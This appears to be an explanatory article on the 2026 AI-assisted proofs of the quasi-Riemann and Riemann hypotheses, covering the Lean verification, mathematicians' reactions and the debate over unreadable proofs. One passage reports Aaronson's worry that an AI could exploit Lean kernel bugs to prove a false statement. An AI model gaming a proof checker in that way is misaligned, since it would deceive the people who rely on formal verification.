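Since a zero with real part β adds a wave that grows like x^β, the error in the prime count grows roughly like √x under the full hypothesis. With OpenAI's theorem alone, the best general guarantee is roughly x^(7/8). (Both figures leave out factors that grow much more slowly.)

For x = 10^16, √x is 10^8, or one hundred million, while x^(7/8) is 10^14, or one hundred trillion, which is a million times larger. There are about 280 trillion primes up to 10^16, so an error of one hundred trillion would be more than a third of the total. The actual error of li(x) there is about 3.2 million.

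| x | Primes up to x | x^(7/8) | √x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | about 2.8 × 10^14 | 10^14 | 10^8 |
| 10^40 | about 1.1 × 10^38 | 10^35 | 10^20 |
| 10^80 | about 5.5 × 10^77 | 10^70 | 10^40 |

The guarantee improves for larger numbers. At 10^40 the permitted error is less than a thousandth of the number of primes, and at 10^80 it is about 2 parts in 100 million. No earlier theorem had given an error bound of the form x^θ with θ below 1. Number theorists had wanted such a bound for over a century, even if 7/8 is itself an unimpressive exponent.

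OpenAI's October theorem leaves open whether any zeros have real parts between 1/2 and 7/8. A zero with real part 0.8, for example, would be compatible with the theorem but would refute the Riemann hypothesis.

Most of what mathematicians wanted from the full hypothesis still follows from the weaker one. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that this is true of "the vast majority of consequences of RH", and called the implications "staggering". Aaronson made the same point a month later. Many theorems only need the error to be smaller than the main term by some fixed power of x, so any θ below 1 gives the same conclusion with worse numbers.

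Gary Miller's test for prime numbers, for example, relied on the generalised Riemann hypothesis. To be sure whether a number n is prime, the test has to try every base up to a limit. Under the generalised hypothesis, the limit is a modest multiple of (ln n)². The standard argument with θ = 7/8 replaces the square with an eighth power. For a number with 100 digits, ln n is about 230, so (ln n)² is about 53,000 and (ln n)⁸ is about 8 × 10^18. Computer scientists would call the test fast in both cases, because the limit grows like a fixed power of the number of digits, but nobody would run the version with the eighth power in practice.

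Other theorems need the full strength of the hypothesis. *The Waring-Goldbach problem in short intervals under the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which concerns sums of powers of primes, assumes the generalised hypothesis in its main theorem, and OpenAI's figure of 7/8 does not improve that theorem. A companion manuscript from OpenAI, dated 5 October, has a figure of 11/12, which is weaker than 7/8.

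### What specialists found in the proof

Quanta Magazine reported on 19 October that human experts had unpacked the quasi-Riemann proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford called the result AI's most significant achievement in mathematics so far, "by quite a margin". Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one contained little that was new. It connects ideas that number theorists already had, and Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

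Some of those ideas were Dunn's and Radziwiłł's own, which helps explain how quickly the two could make sense of the manuscript. Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* also credits techniques that Dunn and other mathematicians developed. The manuscript contains a new sieve, a type of tool that number theorists commonly use to make estimates. The manuscript's stated contribution is making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

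So specialists learned that their existing tools were stronger than they had thought. They had also misjudged how the problem related to the full hypothesis. The number theorist Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, called it "a very strong intermediate result" that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Tao's September warning, that AI would use up famous problems and leave nothing to learn from the answers. But conditions were unusually good, because the paper was readable enough to study, its ingredients were familiar, and the people who had developed some of them were available and keen to read it. A correct proof without any of these advantages could teach mathematicians nothing for years.

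Other researchers were already building on the result. By 15 October, Cureton and Thorner had a version for a wider class of zeta functions, with a Lean proof from the company Axiom, according to the references in *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Liu and Sang had to work through the details of the method to make their small improvements.

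Mathematicians could also use the theorem without understanding it. *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) concerns a number Λ that is zero or less if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Brad Rodgers and Tao had proved that Λ cannot be negative, and the best earlier upper limit was 0.2. The new paper lowers the limit to 0.13963 by assuming OpenAI's theorem at a single point in the argument, and includes a statement that its author examined neither OpenAI's proof nor the Lean version. Mathematicians have always relied on theorems they have not checked, but usually someone else had read the proof first. Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis soon made the new limit obsolete, since it implies that Λ is exactly zero.

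### Excitement and alarm

Mathematicians began reacting long before anyone had digested the release. In a New York Times report of 8 October, reprinted by The Straits Times as *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), Siobhan Roberts quoted Alex Kontorovich, the mathematics chair at Rutgers University. He said the quasi-Riemann proof would be "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked" if a human had produced it. According to Signal Desk, The Verge asked more than three dozen mathematicians about the release, and they described it in words that included overwhelming, surreal and unprecedented.

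The blog Proofs and Prompts collected longer responses in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Its hosts wanted a snapshot of gut feelings, and published each response with the writer's name but not their university or career stage. The collection shows what some mathematicians felt in the first two or three days, but it cannot show how common each feeling was because the writers chose to take part.

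Tim Santens had considered the quasi-Riemann hypothesis "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found a favourite technique of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field, in the solutions of two seemingly unrelated problems. He called these solutions deeply creative. He concluded that mathematicians should take a much wider view of what they do, rather than retreat to whatever they currently regard as the human part of the work, which would keep shrinking.

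On the last day of a national holiday in China, Xiaolei Wu woke up to messages containing the list of solved problems and found almost all the major open questions in group theory on it. Wu had tried many times to solve one of them with ChatGPT. "I had expected this day to arrive", Wu wrote, but perhaps a year later. Some colleagues were still insisting that the solved problems in their own fields had not been so important, a stage Wu had already passed.

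Nicholas Williams saw the release as the end of an era in which solving problems set mathematicians apart, which saddened him. He also pointed out that somebody has to work out which conjectures are worth making. Henry Bradford felt disoriented and worried most about whether bright young people would still have a reason to spend years learning the craft.

Henry Wilton was angrier. Several problems he cared about were on the list, and a quick look suggested that the papers varied wildly in quality. He expected checking and digesting them to take months. But his main objection was to the release itself, which he called "a tsunami that we have no time to prepare for". He argued that open problems are a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries, that they give the field long-term goals and a way to measure progress, and that OpenAI had used up hundreds of them at once.

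Wilton's argument is close to Tao's, but Tao was concerned with the ideas a single problem might yield, while Wilton was defending the community that forms around such problems. The quick explanation of the quasi-Riemann proof partly answers Tao's concern but does little to address Wilton's, because a group theorist whose main problems have all been solved still needs new ones, however well the proofs are explained.

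He also accused OpenAI of ignoring mathematicians' norms by leaving out authors' names, bypassing journals and not disclosing how it chose the problems or how often the model failed. The complaint about failures is only partly fair, because OpenAI had published the total number of problems it tried. Lee suspected commercial motives. She noted that OpenAI was planning a stock market listing and that results like these could support the idea that its models were approaching human-level general intelligence. AGMAI had urged companies not to use mathematical results as marketing.

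Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October, and their recommendations appear in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026). They wanted formal proof to supplement existing mathematical practice rather than replace it, with specialists in each subject guiding the libraries it depends on. They also called for universities to give more credit for different kinds of scholarly work, and for shared collections that include databases and exposition as well as ordinary papers.

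## 20 November 2026: the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and how it was checked

On Friday 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website saying he believed he had discovered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, working with Claude. He released the proof with the note as Lean code in 14 compressed files, but did not release a paper. Few people had expected a proof so soon. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), Terence Tao had predicted after the quasi-Riemann result that a team of humans and AI might solve the full hypothesis by 2050.

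### Alpöge's account of the discovery

Alpöge wrote that the argument came together late on the previous Sunday night. He then messaged Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to ask whether he could announce it. He mentioned "a constraint to respect" but did not explain it. Maier points out that the announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. Alpöge called the timing horrible, said the cynical explanation for it was false, and took sole responsibility for not waiting longer.

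Anthropic describes an earlier attempt by Claude that did not settle the hypothesis but produced a smaller result, which Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then examined. The successful attempt involved much more human direction. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

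By his own account, Alpöge chose the direction. He was trying to combine two ideas from a simpler setting, and he found the corresponding situation in number theory. From there Claude "far outpaced" him. The proof relies heavily on automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions, and he said he had little mastery of the more complicated kinds. He also warned that parts of his description paraphrased an AI-written summary and might make no sense. His note is therefore good evidence of who suggested what, but a poor guide to the details of the proof.

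### Counting zeros with multiplicity

Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's argument about a version of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians proved long ago. That version concerns the number of solutions an equation has in a finite number system.

Stepanov's idea was to construct a polynomial that is zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, so there can be at most 1,000 solutions. But zeros can have multiplicity. For example, (x − 3)² has a zero of multiplicity 2 at x = 3, and it counts as two. If the polynomial of degree 1,000 has a zero of multiplicity 10 at every solution, there can be at most 100 solutions. In general,

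number of solutions × multiplicity ≤ degree

The bound becomes tighter if the multiplicity can be raised faster than the degree.

Finding something similar for the primes is difficult. Mathematicians detect multiplicity with derivatives. For example, (x − 3)² and its derivative, 2(x − 3), are both zero at x = 3. Whole numbers have no derivatives in this sense, so Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns an automorphic form for one group of symmetries into an automorphic form for another, and each lift in the chain takes the place of extra multiplicity.

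Claude suggested using a chain of about √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X, so a sum up to one million needs about 1,000 lifts. Alpöge said this was the suggestion that would most astonish other mathematicians.

He also gave some credit to OpenAI, whose published work included an argument about Siegel zeros that he recognised as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. The timeline in his note, which Claude compiled, begins with a "Stepanov determinant" on 6 October, the day of OpenAI's release, and ends on 16 November. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites from Quanta Magazine, said the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

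### From an upper bound to the critical line

The overall structure is easier to follow than the ingredients. The illustrated guide *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) divides it into a hard estimate about primes and two steps that turn the estimate into the hypothesis. The simplest quantity of the kind that the proof has to estimate is

G(y) = Σ ln p · (y/n − 1) − y ln y + (1 + γ)y

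The sum runs over all powers n of a prime p up to y, and the constant γ is about 0.577. The last two terms cancel the growth the sum would have if the primes followed their average density exactly. This leaves ln 2π, or about 1.838, plus one wave for each nontrivial zero and a tiny correction.

For y = 10, the prime powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. The sum is about 9.114, y ln y is about 23.026 and the last term is about 15.772, so G(10) is about 1.861. That is 0.023 above ln 2π. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the difference can never exceed about 0.0462√y, which is 0.146 at y = 10.

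The proof does not bound this one sum directly. It constructs positive combinations of similar sums and shows that they stay below

x^(1/2 + 9ε)

where ε is a small positive number that the mathematician can choose. The bound holds at every point of a window from Y to Y^(3/2), and there are such windows however far out one looks. A window that starts at 10,000, for example, ends at one million. The theta lifts are part of the proof of this bound.

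If the zeta function had a zero with real part 0.6, that zero would add a wave whose height grows like x^0.6. With ε = 0.01, the upper limit is only x^0.59, so the wave would exceed it for some large enough x. An upper limit is enough because the wave rises as well as falls. Waves from other zeros can't hide this one, because a standard tool called the Mellin transform separates the contributions. The same reasoning excludes every real part above 1/2, with a smaller ε for zeros closer to the line. Since the zeros come in pairs mirrored across the line, there are none to the left of it either.

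Almost all the difficulty is therefore in proving the upper bound. The guide reports a separate Lean check that the bound implies the hypothesis.

### Seventeen million lines and no paper

The archive contains 175,187 files and about 17.4 million lines of code. Volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in it, according to Maier. Jay (2026) writes in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, that the archive is seven times the size of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, and that only one file has any comments. The volunteers also found that the final argument needs only 6.6 per cent of the code. Most of the rest builds up established theories that nobody had yet added to Mathlib.

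Alpöge and Claude had produced a version in ordinary mathematical language, but Alpöge refused to post it, calling it a "massive unreadable travesty of 'slop'". According to a footnote in his note, it was more than 250,000 pages long. He wrote that its first theorem opens by establishing that a number other than 1/2 must be greater or smaller than 1/2.

Many news reports repeated the page count. According to Landymore, Alpöge wrote on X on 23 November that the page count was a joke and that he had deliberately made the document long. Landymore gives the real length as 60,000 pages. No specialist could read that in a reasonable time either, but the larger figure is a bad measure of the proof's complexity.

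Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that OpenAI's Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the company's written proof. When the two differ, a successful check of the Lean proof confirms the theorem but is little evidence that the written argument is correct. Alpöge had released only code, so this problem did not arise.

### The first day of checks

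Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard had listed what to check in a Lean proof: whether the formal statement is the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it exploits a kernel bug. The people who checked Alpöge's proof followed this list, starting with the code.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled the proof first, followed by Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University. Compiling turns the source code into the full chain of elementary steps that a kernel can check. According to Jay, this takes 21 hours on a high-end rented machine, but Sutherland had finished by the afternoon of 20 November. According to his log, the other results followed quickly that day.

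| Finished on 20 November (UTC) | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | Compile all files | No errors |
| about 18:17 | Run every compiled file through Lean's kernel again | All accepted |
| 19:05 | Check the whole proof with nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust | Accepted |
| 21:19 | Check the whole proof with con-leche | Accepted |
| 21:19 | Compare the theorems with the intended statements | All five match |
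| about 21:55 | Check every compiled file with lean4lean, another separate checker | All accepted |

Nanoda and con-leche worked from an export, a single data file of about 62 gigabytes that contains the finished proof. An export cannot run code, so malicious instructions hidden in the source files could not have interfered with these checks. Con-leche took three and a quarter minutes on 64 processor threads, and nanoda took about 28 minutes on 80. Breitner had just created con-leche when the proof appeared.

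Two problems arose during the checks, but neither was a sign of an error in the proof. Five files exceeded lean4lean's default limit on the number of steps and passed once Sutherland raised it. An older version of con-leche, supplied with Lean, could not check the proof because it lacked support for one type of definition, which the newer version supports.

Sutherland also looked for hidden assumptions and found the three axioms that ordinary mathematics in Lean uses. The first lets two statements that imply each other count as equal. The second is a form of the axiom of choice, which lets a mathematician pick an element from any collection that is not empty. The third lets related objects, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4, be treated as the same. He also compared 8,322 Mathlib files byte by byte with the official copies, which rules out an altered definition in the library.

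He compared the statements using a "challenge" file that contains the five theorems without proofs and imports only Mathlib. A program then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly those statements.

At 13:55 UTC on 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities published their joint statement, which covers every item on Buzzard's list. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem was Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.

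The statement may have been premature in listing Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the exported proof. Maier reported that this run was still going on the morning of 22 November, as was part of the official comparison test that Buzzard was waiting for. Little was left to check, because the same kernel had already accepted every file separately and the other checkers had accepted the export. Sutherland told Scientific American that the probability of anything "fishy" was about zero.

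Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the main checks on his university's servers. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they all finished without errors on 21 November. He and Sutherland both ran their checks using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Claude was involved in both the proof and its verification. But the proof checkers determined the results, and both mathematicians published files that let others repeat the work.

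### The classical and the generalised hypothesis

The communities' endorsement covers only the classical Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's code proves four other theorems, including the generalised hypothesis for all Dirichlet L-functions, and the joint statement does not mention them. Sutherland and Rubinstein checked all five results.

The generalised theorems passed the same machine checks, but their wording is newer. Mathlib's statement about the zeta function predates the proof, while the statements about Dirichlet L-functions were part of Alpöge's release, as Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out. That page goes through them clause by clause and shows why small details, such as the choice between < and ≤, matter.

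The function L(s) from the October proof, which has no terms for multiples of 3, provides an example. Leaving out the even numbers too gives another Dirichlet L-function:

1 − 1/5^s + 1/7^s − 1/11^s + … = L(s) · (1 + 1/2^s)

The factor 1 + 1/2^s is zero at about s = 4.53i and again at regular intervals of about 9.06i. These points are also zeros of the new function, and their real part is 0, not 1/2. The generalised hypothesis therefore has to be limited to zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0, because "greater than or equal to" would make it false.

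Alpöge's version has the strict inequality. To be sure of the generalised result, a reader needs to examine about twenty lines and the library definitions they use. Rubinstein has published an explanation of why the five theorems mean what they should. The name "generalised Riemann hypothesis" can also mislead, because mathematicians often use it for much broader families of functions. Alpöge expects the method to extend to the zeta functions of larger number systems but has not released a proof.

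### The 940-page manuscript

A few hours after the announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a different proposed proof of the generalised hypothesis on his blog. Some early reports presented the two as rivals. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) identified the author as Alessandro Masullo and said that the work was done entirely without AI. Masullo's former doctoral supervisor, Brian Conrad, had been studying it for months. They had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the draft before announcing it, but Vakil now thought it best to release it at once.

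The draft is 940 pages long. About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found in it with the help of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo himself had said the manuscript was far from ready. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on a number theory blog, Persiflage (2026) gave little weight to the AI reports because ChatGPT often treats easily fixed errors as serious. Persiflage still doubted that the proof would work, and thought Vakil should not have lent it the implicit backing of his office.

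Masullo's argument is completely different from Alpöge's, and neither depends on the other, so an error in Masullo's manuscript would not affect the Lean proof. If Masullo could repair the error, mathematicians would have a second proof, written by someone who can explain it.

### A proof 200 times shorter

Alpöge had predicted that others would soon simplify his argument. Volunteers were the first to try, deleting code that the final theorems did not use. Jay reports that this could remove only about 8 per cent of the code, and that the reduced version never compiled.

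On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a new Lean proof of the same five theorems. A compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. A second edition of about 300,000 lines has a clearer structure and documentation for human readers. An ordinary computer with 24 gigabytes of memory can build the new proof in one to two hours.

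Sernau said he could not reveal much about the method, but explained that it involved replacing defined terms with their full definitions, which produced one long, flat proof. He could then look for shortcuts between steps that had been in different files, and pack the result into new definitions afterwards. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, and the people involved mainly gave direction and advice.

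The short proof also made it possible to finish the checks left incomplete in the first round. On 26 November, Rubinstein completed the full official comparison test on it in five hours. All six kernels, including Lean's own, accepted the proof, and its five theorems are identical to Alpöge's. Sutherland got the same result in runs that isolated the proof from the rest of the machine. Confirmation of the hypothesis therefore no longer depends on the 17-million-line version.

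No mathematician had read the new proof in full when Sernau released it, and it too came without a paper. Jay estimates that 76,000 lines correspond to just under 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, using the ratio between Alpöge's code and his 250,000 pages. Using 60,000 pages instead of 250,000 gives about 310. Both estimates are very rough, since a line of compact code probably contains more mathematics than a line of the original.

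### Attempts at a readable version

Other mathematicians began writing their own explanations within a day. Rubinstein posted a 164-page draft on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day, which he wrote with Claude, Codex and Google's Gemini. It covers only the zeta function and uses the language of classical number theory. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers, and works through the simplest case of the construction in full. But it only reduces the inequality to thirteen hypotheses and does not fully prove any of them.

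By 1 December, the number theorist Jack Thorne had given a talk on the proof at Cambridge. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

The next day, Olga Holtz posted *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, a shorter account that builds on the work of Alpöge, Sernau and Rubinstein. Holtz (2026) shows that it is enough to control an average of a prime sum from one side at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. These points become very sparse, but they are still enough to detect any zero to the right of the critical line. Like Rubinstein, she explains how the hypothesis follows from an arithmetic bound on primes but does not prove the bound. Mathematicians still had to rely on the Lean code for that proof.

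## 26 November 2026: what mathematicians told NPR

Brumfiel's report went out six days after Alpöge's announcement. This section is based only on that report's title and short summary, which do not show whom Brumfiel interviewed, what those people said or whether any of them worked for an AI company.

They do not name the Riemann hypothesis either, but the description and the date point to it. NPR refers to an old hypothesis that "has been verified correct by AI", and mathematicians do not call the Navier–Stokes problem a hypothesis. OpenAI had released its proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis seven weeks earlier.

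The phrase "verified correct by AI" is inaccurate. Claude helped to find the proof and write it in Lean, but proof checkers verified it. The Lean and Mathlib communities also relied on human experts, who had checked the formal statement. The phrase could mislead people deciding whether to believe the result by suggesting that one AI model had vouched for another's work.

In the title, NPR calls the solution "AI-generated", which is closer to the truth but leaves out Alpöge's months of work with Claude and his choice of the direction that led to the proof.

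NPR's summary ends with the question of whether anyone will ever understand the discovery. On 23 November, Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. Alpöge was planning a proper paper and talks. Rubinstein's draft guide, the most detailed attempt at an explanation so far, listed the parts he still had to write. Nobody fully understood the proof when the report aired, but it was far too early to conclude that nobody ever would.

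### The NPR item of 28 November

Two days later, Brumfiel's second item had a more doubtful headline, in which mathematicians were trying to find out whether AI had solved the problem. If this meant whether the proof was correct, it was out of date. The Lean and Mathlib communities had endorsed the proof a week earlier, and the shorter version had passed the full official comparison test on 26 November.

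The headline makes more sense if "solved" means that mathematicians have understood and accepted the solution. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, treats this as a separate stage. The institute called the announcement of a formally verified proof "a moment of enormous historic significance", but expected the path from there to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. It acknowledged that it wrote its prize rules when formal verification was much less developed, but defended the principles behind them, which require a solution to be correct and to gain the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

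Others were already using the word without this condition. On the same day, Plus Maths wrote that the hypothesis had been a leading unsolved problem until AI was used to solve it.

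## Late November and December 2026: does a proof that nobody can read count?

NPR ended its summary by asking whether anyone will ever understand the discovery. Philosophers, mathematicians and one psychiatrist were arguing in print about whether a proof that nobody understands is a proof at all. Much of their disagreement is easier to follow if the reader separates three questions: whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, whether anyone has proved it, and whether anyone knows why it holds.

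### Whether the hypothesis is true

Doubts about the result were reasonable on the first day. According to the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that the proof was correct, and no human could reasonably claim to understand it or be responsible for it. The statement went online on the morning of 21 November, about three hours before the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. The certification resolved the objection about certainty, but not the one about understanding and responsibility.

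Aaronson had written his first response within hours of the announcement. He worried about bugs in Lean's kernel, since some past bugs had allowed proofs that 0 = 1. A bug like that makes every statement provable, including the Riemann hypothesis. Multiplying both sides of 0 = 1 by any number shows that the number equals 0, so all numbers are equal and every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2. Aaronson thought a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such flaws, but he saw no sign of this and bet that the proof would stand.

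By the next day, several separate checkers had accepted the proof. Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof could be wrong only if all of them had failed. Few published theorems have passed such a strict test, and the debate soon turned to what the checkers had accepted.

### De Toffoli and Duede's argument

After the announcement, De Toffoli and Duede called the result an "empty triumph". They argued that a proof must be shareable and intelligible, so that mathematicians can grasp its ideas, explain them to each other and see why the theorem is true. In their view, the AI-written code allows none of this, so it is not a proof in the full sense.

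This is compatible with the hypothesis being true. In their September post on the Navier–Stokes problem, De Toffoli and Duede distinguished logical proof from intelligible proof. They accepted that a Lean proof meets the logical standard exactly and provides certainty, but held that a genuine proof must also be intelligible. The difference seldom mattered in the past, because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas behind it. They compared OpenAI's result to 42 in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which a computer gives as the answer to life, the universe and everything.

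They give two main reasons for the first premise. One is that a proof justifies believing a theorem without relying on anyone's word, because in principle people can check it themselves. The other is that mathematicians who understand an argument can connect it with what they already know and apply it to other problems. De Toffoli and Duede quote the Clay Mathematics Institute, which gave a similar reason for wanting a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations: a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding".

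### Whether a proof needs a reader

David Hilbert's definition of a proof, from about a hundred years ago, leaves readers out entirely. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, restates it. A proof is a finite list of formal statements, and each statement B on the list must either be a logical axiom or come after two earlier statements of the form

A and A ⇒ B

The last statement on the list is the theorem. By this definition, a list of 17 million lines is as much a proof as a list of three lines. Lean uses a different logical system, but its kernel also checks that each step follows from fixed rules. De Toffoli and Duede would reply that Hilbert defined only the logical notion. To that extent, the dispute is about which notion the word "proof" should refer to when used on its own.

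Their point about justification goes beyond the choice of a word, but it is weaker than it looks. Reading Alpöge's code at one line per second would take 201 days without a break, so in practice nobody will check it personally, and anyone who runs a checker has to trust the program and the machine. But a patient reader could follow the code "in principle", since every step is elementary. If the test is what people can do in practice, many long readable proofs fail it too. De Toffoli and Duede themselves say that mathematicians must trust each other outside their own specialities.

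The point about use is stronger, because it explains why mathematicians would be unhappy with a correct proof that taught them nothing. But it is a reason to want more than a formal proof, and someone can accept the point and still say that Alpöge and Claude proved the theorem.

Intelligibility is not enough by itself either. De Toffoli and Duede give the example of William Thurston, who had a major insight about the geometry of three-dimensional spaces but published incomplete proofs. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained in 1993 that such work could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration", because other mathematicians could neither rely on it nor get much credit for finishing it.

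### Kernels and referees

The most direct defence of the formal proof came from an outsider, the forensic psychiatrist Hiroki Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*. Journals ask referees to judge five things at once: whether the argument is correct, whether it proves what the paper claims, whether the result matters, whether others can understand it and, indirectly, who deserves credit. Fukui argues that a kernel can check the first completely and the second partly, but cannot check the other three.

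Referees are not very reliable at the first job. Fukui cites Melvyn Nathanson, who wrote in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* that many papers in refereed journals are not really refereed, and he thought this was true of most. Editors of leading journals told Christian Greiffenhagen in interviews that they judge a paper's importance before its correctness is checked, and that they do not treat the check as a guarantee. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields Medal winner, found years after publication that a key lemma in one of his own papers was wrong. He concluded that readers seldom check difficult technical arguments by an author they trust, and spent his last years working on foundations for computer-checked mathematics.

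Fukui also reported a failed proof of his own. He had submitted a paper of about 60 pages arguing that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. (In a magic square, every row, column and diagonal has the same sum.) A reviewer thought the proof was very unlikely to be right but could not say where it went wrong, and suggested formalising it in Lean.

Doing so exposed the gap. At one step, Fukui needed certain expressions never to equal a square number, but the manuscript showed only that they were not squares as formulas. This is not enough, because t² + 1, for example, is not the square of any polynomial but equals 1, a square number, at t = 0. Fukui had to state the missing claim as a separate hypothesis in Lean, and then saw that the paper did not prove it.

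Fukui contrasts the Riemann proof with Shinichi Mochizuki's proposed proof of the abc conjecture, another problem in number theory. In 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap in Mochizuki's proof that they thought no small change could repair. A refereed journal still published his papers in 2021, but most number theorists never accepted the proof. Alpöge's proof had no referee, and experts accepted it as correct within a day. The two proofs did not face the same test, since nobody has formalised Mochizuki's argument, but the contrast still shows that publication in a refereed journal can be weaker evidence than a successful formal check.

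A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement is the intended one, and an early Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis came close to being wrong. It lacked the current exception for s = 1. If Lean's value for the zeta function at that point had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to Riemann's conjecture. Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed the danger, and David Loeffler and Michael Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98. People found and fixed this problem before anyone had a proof, and Fukui regards such work on statements as the new form of refereeing.

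Fukui and the two philosophers therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Fukui uses the term "understanding debt" for the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why it is true, and thinks closing that gap is now the central scholarly task.

### Earlier proofs that nobody could check alone

Mathematicians had argued about proofs beyond any one reader's reach for fifty years.

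| Result | Announced | What people could read then | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | 1976 | The strategy, but not all the computer's work | 2005 |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 1983 | Hundreds of articles, with one case unfinished | By November 2026 |
| Kepler conjecture | 1998 | About 250 pages, plus three gigabytes of computation | 2014 |
| Riemann hypothesis | 2026 | A four-page note | With the announcement |

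The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken supposed that some map needs five, and took the smallest such map. They showed that it must contain at least one arrangement of countries from a finite list. For each arrangement, they used a computer to show that the map could be made smaller and that any four-colouring of the smaller map would yield a four-colouring of the original. The smaller map does have a four-colouring, because the original was the smallest that does not. The original must then have one too, which contradicts the assumption that it needs five colours, so no map needs five.

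The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that accepting the four-colour proof brought an empirical element into mathematics, since people had to trust a computer run. Georges Gonthier later checked a version of the proof with the small kernel of the proof assistant Coq, which removed the need to trust special-purpose code. But the four-colour proof was easier to defend than the Riemann proof was at first, because a reader could understand why the argument worked and leave only the case-by-case checking to the machine. In Alpöge's release, the main argument was in the code too.

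The Kepler conjecture says that the densest way to pack equal balls is the way greengrocers stack oranges. Referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent years on Thomas Hales's proof and reportedly declared themselves "99% certain" of it, but they could not check all the computations. Hales started a project to formalise the whole proof while the review was stalled. Both sides can use this case. For Fukui, it is the first time a machine certified a proof that referees could not, while De Toffoli and Duede point out that Hales was checking an intelligible argument that already existed.

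The classification of finite simple groups is a different kind of precedent, because people wrote and read it without relying mainly on computers. About a hundred authors contributed, and no referee read the whole proof. Mathematicians treated it as complete in 1983, but one case remained open until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it in more than 1,200 pages. If a proof counted only when one person understood all of it, this one might not count. A more reasonable requirement is that specialists understand the parts and how they fit together. As of 20 November, the Riemann proof did not yet meet that requirement either.

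The Clay Mathematics Institute has to use these distinctions to decide whether to award its one-million-dollar prize. On 4 December, Forshaw (2026) reported in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said it had not decided what to do.

### Move 37 and the telescope

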